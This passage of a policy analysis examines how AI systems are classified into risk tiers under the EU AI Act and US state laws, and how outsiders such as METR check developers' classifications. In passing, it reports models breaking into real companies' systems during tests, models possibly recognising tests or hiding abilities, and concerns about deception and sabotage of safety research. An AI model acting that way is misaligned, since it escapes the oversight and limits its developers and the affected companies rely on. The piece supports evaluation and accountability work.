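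Legislators usually require certification and approval only for the upper tier, so a company that puts its product in the lower tier avoids both. The US Food and Drug Administration avoids this problem by starting new types of medical device in the highest class. Elsewhere, the law needs to place some duty on companies that say the strict rules don't apply to them. Even a light duty can reveal under-classified systems that regulators would miss with a much heavier duty on high-risk systems alone.

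### Documenting and registering an exception in the EU

The EU places a light duty of this kind on developers whose systems have a listed use but qualify for an exception for minor tasks. Article 6(4) of the AI Act requires the developer to document its assessment before the system goes on sale, and to hand it over if a national authority asks. Under Article 49(2), the developer must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Both duties will start to matter in December 2027, when the rules on listed uses begin to apply.

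Article 80 sets out what happens if the authority doubts the developer's answer:

1. A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is really high-risk evaluates it against the conditions for the exceptions and the European Commission's guidelines.
2. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the developer to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline.
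3. If the developer misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict the product or take it off the market.
4. If the authority establishes that the developer misclassified the system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements, the developer faces a fine even if it then complies.

A developer that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time therefore doesn't face a fine under Article 80. That seems fair, given how often trained people disagree about tiers, but it means the authority may have to prove what the developer intended. Either side can use the developer's own document as evidence. If the maker of a tool for reformatting CVs went through its features one by one and misjudged one of them, the document is good evidence of an honest mistake. But a document that leaves out a ranking feature shown in the company's sales video suggests that the mistake was deliberate.

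An authority could also argue that the developer sold a high-risk system without meeting the ordinary duties for such systems. Article 99 allows fines for that without proof of intent, although the authority has to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when it sets the amount.

Developers can avoid the documentation and registration by claiming that their product has no listed use. For example, a company could describe its CV tool as general document software and conclude that it has nothing to do with employment. It wouldn't have to produce a written assessment for the authority or register the tool in the database. Article 80 wouldn't apply either, because that procedure is for systems whose developers relied on an exception. The authority could still act under its general powers if it found the product. But a company that admits its tool is for recruitment and claims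 an exception has more paperwork than one that denies the connection, when it should have less.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete the registration duty for exempted systems and keep the documentation duty. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which led to the July 2026 amendment, argues that these systems don't pose a significant risk, so making developers register them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". Authorities could still ask to see the assessment.

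In December, officials gave member states further reasons for the change in a slide presentation, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). By default, developers have to register only high-risk systems, and under the change they would no longer have to register exempted ones. Market surveillance authorities can supervise any AI system and act on complaints. The officials also described the documentation duty and the Article 80 procedure as safeguards against overuse of the exceptions. They acknowledged that the Act doesn't specify a format for the documentation, and said further guidance "could be considered".

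The argument about the default rule is circular, because when an exempted system goes on sale, only its developer has decided that it isn't high-risk. The argument about complaints also has a weakness, because a rejected job applicant is unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. Without the database, an authority would also have had trouble using its right to request assessments, because it would have had no list of the developers that had written one.

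Two data protection bodies advised against this change in January 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported simplifying the Act in general, but argued in a press release about their joint opinion that this change would significantly undermine accountability and give developers an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

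The joint opinion also raised more practical objections, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Without registration, deployers would find it harder to check a product before buying it, and authorities would be slower to respond to problems. The two bodies also considered the savings marginal. The European Commission had estimated that the whole package of amendments would save €297 million to €433 million. Dropping registration probably accounted for a small share of that, because a developer that has already written its assessment only has to copy the main facts into a form.

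Parliament and the member states both restored the registration duty, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss attributes the reversal to the data protection bodies' objections. In the preamble to the final amendment, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says its content should be simpler and more proportionate. The legislators therefore deleted two of the form's nine fields, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The table gives an invented entry for the tool that reformats CVs.

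| Field | Example | Still required? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name, address and contact details | A software company in Lyon | Yes |
| The same details for anyone submitting the form on its behalf | None | Yes |
| The same details for its authorised representative, if it has one | None | Yes |
| Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system | CV Formatter 3 | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Puts CVs into one layout and sorts degrees into categories | Yes |
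| Exception relied on | Preparatory task | Yes |
| Short summary of the reasons | It gives no weight to the information it extracts | No |
| Status | On the market | Yes |
| Member states where it is available | France and Belgium | No |

The legislators kept the most important information, so the authority still knows that the product exists and which exception its developer claims. But they removed the summary of reasons, which was probably the most informative field on the form and which a developer could have copied from an assessment it still has to write. A rival company can now see that CV Formatter 3 relies on the exception for preparatory work, but only an authority can ask for the reasons. The legislators also deleted the last field, so an official in Portugal can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the product there.

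### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

US Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed self-certification in November 2023 in their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The bill's upper tier, "critical-impact" AI, covered systems that posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights and were used for significant decisions in one of three areas: collecting people's biometric data without their consent, directly managing critical infrastructure, and criminal justice. The lower tier, "high-impact" AI, covered decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit, and for these the bill mainly required reports to the Commerce Department.

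A company with a critical-impact system would have had to assess its risks and certify to the Commerce Department that it met the department's standards. The department would have had to write those standards first, with help from an advisory committee. AI that sets the output of power stations would probably have been in the critical-impact tier, because it directly manages infrastructure.

The certificate would have covered compliance with the standards, but the company would still have decided whether its system was critical-impact. A utility that decided its software only advised the people running the grid would have had nothing to certify. For companies that put themselves in the upper tier, the bill was stricter than the EU's registration duty, but it was weaker for companies that didn't. North American utilities had shown the danger of letting companies classify themselves in 2008,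 when most of them reported that they owned no critical assets and so avoided most of the security rules.

The bill also set fines differently from the EU, which bases its caps on turnover. The maximum was $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a large company sold a grid system for $2 million, it could have been fined up to $4 million, however high its total revenue. A small company that sold a system for $100,000 could have been fined up to $300,000. The EU can therefore fine a large company far more heavily than the bill would have allowed, but a very small one less.

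The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. No federal bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to revive its combination of a critical-impact tier and self-certification, although Thune has led the Senate majority since January 2025. The bill that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in September 2025 would instead bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme and supplied the information it requested. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is about slowing or shutting down AI.

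### The caps on fines

A fine can make developers classify their systems more honestly only if they expect it to cost more than compliance. Article 99 of the EU Act sets three caps on fines, each combining a fixed amount with a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million | 3% |
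| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

The cap is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The July amendment did not change the amounts or percentages, but it extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps" for everything except prohibited practices. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees.

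A developer that deliberately misclassifies a high-risk system would most likely face the 3 percent cap, because it has also failed to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The penalty for only failing to register an exempted system is less clear. Article 99 lists failure to register a high-risk system as a breach, but not failure to register an exempted one, so member states decide the penalty, which may be a warning. The Commission's AI Office has broader powers over the companies it supervises, which include those that build a product on their own general-purpose model. Under the amendment published by the Future of Life Institute, it can fine them for breaching any provision of the Act, including those Article 99 doesn't list. Two companies that fail to register an exempted system could therefore face very different penalties if one built its own model and the other licensed one.

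### Does the fine exceed the cost of complying?

Let p be the chance that an authority catches a misclassified system, F the fine and C the cost of complying with the high-risk duties. If nothing else matters to the developer, the fine deters it only when

p × F > C

A 2021 estimate put the first-year cost of compliance for a firm with 50 employees at between €216,000 and €319,000. If the firm has a turnover of €5 million, its fine is capped at the lower of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, which is €150,000. Even if the authority were certain to catch the firm and imposed the maximum, the fine would cost less than compliance. A small firm's turnover has to reach €7.2 million before the maximum fine matches the lower estimate, and about €10.6 million before it matches the higher one.

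The table makes the same calculation for larger companies, assuming that their costs are the same and that the authority imposes the maximum fine.

| Annual turnover | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | Over 100%, so the fine can't deter on its own |
| €100 million, small mid-cap before July 2026 | €15 million | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| €100 million, small mid-cap since July 2026 | €3 million | 7.2% to 10.6% |
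| €1 billion | €30 million | 0.7% to 1.1% |

A chance of about 1 percent of being caught is enough to deter a company with a turnover of €1 billion. The July amendment cut the maximum fine for the mid-cap in the table by four-fifths, so an authority would have to catch five times as many such companies to deter them as much as before.

These results depend heavily on the cost estimate. It dates from the year the Commission proposed the Act, and legislators have since allowed smaller companies to use simplified technical documents. A firm that already has a quality management system, as most makers of medical devices do, would also spend less. But the estimate covers only the first year, and a company with a billion euros in turnover would probably spend more than a firm with 50 employees. If it spent ten times as much, the chance of detection would have to be between 7 and 11 percent. The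 chance would also have to be that high if the company's costs didn't change but authorities usually imposed a tenth of the maximum fine.

### What the calculation leaves out

A developer that gets caught doesn't save the cost of compliance, because the authority orders it to comply as well. It may also lose sales. If L is the value of the lost sales, complying from the start is cheaper when

p × (F + C + L) > C

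This makes a large difference for the firm with €5 million in turnover. Even with no lost sales, a 59 percent chance of detection would be enough at the lower cost estimate, or 68 percent at the higher one. If the authority takes the product off the market for six months and the firm loses €500,000 in sales, the required chance falls to between 25 and 33 percent. For a small developer, the order to withdraw the product can therefore matter far more than the fine.

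The formula assumes that the firm would pay the maximum fine every time it was caught, but under Article 80 a firm that fixes the problem on time pays only if the authority proves that it meant to avoid the rules. If the authority proved this in half of cases, and the firm lost no sales, the required chance of being caught would rise to between 74 and 81 percent. The firm also gains by delaying, because if it is caught after three years, it has avoided three years of upkeep, and its software may be near the end of its life anyway.

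Large companies also have more to lose than the fine. The Future of Life Institute's text allows the AI Office to impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on companies that ignore its orders. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. The office must also publish its decisions and name the company, which could drive away customers. But it can close a case without a fine if the company makes binding commitments to comply, so a company might expect to settle if caught.

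Customers may enforce the rules before any authority does. A bank that buys software for scoring borrowers has legal duties as a deployer, and its lawyers will probably ask why the developer thinks the software isn't high-risk. A developer that depends on a few large customers can't easily ignore that question. Small shops and restaurants that buy a cheap hiring tool online are much less likely to ask.

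The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the rules and weighs up whether to break them. Many small firms will comply because the law requires it. Others will misclassify a system without knowing it, and a larger fine does little to deter such mistakes.

Legislators could raise the cap for small firms, but a fine of several times €150,000 might bankrupt a firm whose main offence was interpreting an unclear law in its own favour. Making compliance cheaper could have a similar effect. If simpler paperwork cut the first-year cost to €100,000, the firm with €5 million in turnover would have a financial reason to comply if it expected a 40 percent chance of detection, even with no lost sales. That is still a high detection rate for an authority to achieve when the developer holds most of the evidence.

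## How could outsiders check a developer's classification?

When a developer places its system in a tier, it claims that customers will use the system as described, that its tests were sound, that the tier follows from the results, and that the tier's safeguards are working. An outsider needs a different kind of access to check each claim.

| Question | Access the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Is the stated use the real use? | Sales material, contracts, and records of what customers do with the system |
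| Were the tests sound? | The test questions, settings and raw results, and a copy of the model, preferably without its usual safeguards |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The criteria, with proof of when the developer wrote them, and the internal discussion, including any dissent |
| Are the safeguards in place? | The live product, its monitoring records and the staff who run it |

A competitor can often check the stated use against the developer's own website. But a company selling a CV-reformatting tool might demonstrate a ranking feature only in private sales meetings. To discover this, a checker would need to see customer records or talk to customers.

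Outsiders can easily neglect to check whether a safeguard works, because a developer can describe one that doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. An outsider who read only the company's description of its safeguards would also have missed the gap.

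### Reading the developer's file

The easiest check is to read the developer's written case and look for mistakes. METR did this with Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also small, and its questions were too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

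METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of any public sign of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. A developer can therefore reach the right tier by a bad argument, and a checker who reports only "we agree" hides the risk that the same argument might give the wrong tier for the next model.

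METR's October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had carried out real cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The reviewers had to judge whether "low" was right for the models Anthropic had in July.

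Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They saw the internal version of the report and nothing else. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusion before publication.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models improve, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

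The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they didn't change their view of the overall risk. Even a careful reader of the published report would have been too optimistic about this safeguard.

In a second case, the private evidence concerned whether AI had doubled the pace of development, which is Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The company's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of the company's main indicators implied a factor of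 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both versions of Anthropic's report are defensible given the numbers, but only readers of the private one could see how close the decision was.

### Repeating the tests

An outsider with access to the model can run new tests instead of relying on the developer's. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR had chosen the tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were too easy to establish one. METR concluded, partly from other evidence that Anthropic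 supplied, that the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Repeating tests is therefore better at showing that a tier is too low than at showing that it is high enough. A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability has that ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the test may have been weak or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR (2026) raised the second possibility in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

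Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer's own checks can miss serious misalignment. Four times, its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because an error by an outside testing partner had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that checks before release hadn't warned the company of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the same behaviour, but tests written after an incident mostly guard against a repeat of it.

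### Working inside the company

A full audit combines documents, tests and interviews. When METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, it read unredacted drafts as well as the published text, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

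The access has since grown. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over whether the METR staff publish their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

A developer can uncover problems just by preparing for an outside review. In July, Anthropic announced three of the four break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. It found the fourth in August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the first search had missed. That break-in dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

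Giving outside evaluators access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public can see it. METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see which evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it shows.

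### Sampling, incident reports and whistleblowers

Full audits are too expensive for the thousands of hiring tools and credit scorers in the EU's high-risk tier. A regulator could instead draw a random sample of systems and examine those closely. If a share f of developers have chosen too low a tier, and the regulator examines n systems and recognises every error, then

P(finding at least one error) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

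If 5 percent of systems are misclassified, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Checking such a sample is an inexpensive way to learn whether a law has a general problem, but it does much less to deter individual developers. If there are 10,000 systems, each has a 0.6 percent chance of selection, which is too low for the EU's fines to deter even most large companies. A regulator could sample more heavily among systems that affect many people or that were placed in a lower tier than competing systems.

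Random sampling from a register also misses systems that developers never registered, just as Anthropic's first search missed some relevant transcripts.

Regulators receive incident reports without having to search for them, but only after something has gone wrong. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Neither deadline helps with an incident nobody has noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. A report doesn't establish that the tier was wrong, since a correctly classified system can still fail. Several similar incidents in a supposedly low-risk product would be better evidence of misclassification.

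Employees often know about a doubtful classification before anyone else. At Boeing, an engineer's question about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor never reached the regulator. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees covered by the law can also call a state hotline, which matters if the officers themselves approved the tier. California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

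### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can sometimes challenge a company using only what it has published. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at the High level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

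OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with tasks such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. It also withheld full access from other companies' software and reserved the riskiest cybersecurity work for vetted professionals, Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the release. The dispute was instead about the danger that the model itself might act against its users or developer.

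OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the complaint.

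The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the rule and the grade, but it couldn't settle the case without knowing what OpenAI had meant by the rule and how independently the model could work. OpenAI's explanation may well be sincere, but a company that interprets its own ambiguous rule after grading a model has a lot of freedom to choose the reading that suits it. Punishing OpenAI, which chose the higher grade as a precaution, could also make the next company less cautious if a doubtful "High" leads to legal trouble and a doubtful "below High" doesn't.

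### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The three laws differ most in who checks the framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
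|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal process |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In California and New York, a developer could describe a very modest role for outsiders and still comply. The law firm Latham & Watkins characterises this description as a policy commitment that the developer writes for itself. California's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so the state's attorney general can act against a company that exaggerates. But the attorney general would need evidence that the statement was misleading, and the company holds most of that evidence.

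Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page also mentions rules on publishing the audit results.

### Does the Illinois audit cover the classification itself?

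Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run biology tests before every release and then have a named officer decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. An auditor can confirm that the staff ran the tests and that the officer signed the decision. It is less clear whether the auditor may also conclude that the decision was wrong.

Most law firms describe the audit in Illinois's AI safety law as a check on compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls. Latham & Watkins describes a check on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster limit the audit to the Act's requirements for frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit more broadly,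 as an examination of "model risks and mitigations".

The narrower reading seems more likely, but it still leaves the auditor some room to check the classification. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, which would be odd if the job were only to check signatures. Suppose the framework said that a model moves up a tier when at least 12 of 16 novices complete a set task with its help. An auditor who counted 13 could report that the developer had broken its own rule by leaving the model in the lower tier. If the criterion were "significant help", the auditor could do little more than ask whether the developer had considered the question.

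An audit can check more of a company's classification when the company's thresholds are precise, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field has the same difficulty, because AI companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Auditors can't fill that gap until researchers develop such methods.

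A company can also decide which promises to put in the document that the law covers. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Illinois requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use, which may close that gap. But an auditor who checks the legal framework might never examine a stricter promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

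Illinois could remove most of the doubt by having auditors separately assess whether a reasonable expert with the same evidence would have put each model in the same tier. Auditors would sometimes have to say they couldn't tell, but that answer would also be useful to the attorney general.

### The White House accord and the EU code

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls those auditors should expect to find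 aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

The accord will still bring auditors into these companies a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that receives an unfavorable audit risks embarrassment more than a penalty.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to checking the classification itself. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, companies should define risk tiers for their models and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They should also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators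 and found none. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's reasoning or the evaluators'.

### Objections to relying on auditors

An auditor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois prohibits any other financial interest between the two and doesn't let the fee depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law. The developer still picks the auditor and can replace it the next year. A regulator could solve this by assigning auditors and paying them from a charge on the industry.

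Personal ties can affect a reviewer's independence as much as money can. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in published reviews that the company's evidence was inadequate, which partly answers Gyges. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient, though it can't withdraw a legal right of access like the one in Illinois.

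Qualified auditors are also scarce. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. This looks manageable for the largest developers. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, that would take 36 people. Giving each of 10,000 high-risk products its own team of that size would take 60,000 people, so most products will have to rely on paperwork and sampling.

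Developers object that audits could expose trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The concern is reasonable, and publishing a faster way to train models could increase the danger that the audit was supposed to reduce. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a regulator or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality. Cotra's argument for openness is also persuasive here, because researchers can't improve risk assessment methods if the evidence behind each judgement stays private.

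Tests tend to understate what a model can do, and no contract or law can fix that. Checkers can reduce the error by testing models without safeguards, trying harder to draw out their abilities, and comparing the results with records of real use. Anthropic's August report lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A regulator could respond by requiring the higher tier whenever a model comes close to a threshold or testers fail to find an upper limit, as happened when METR tested Mythos 5. This would put some harmless models in the higher tier, but their developers could avoid that by paying for better tests.
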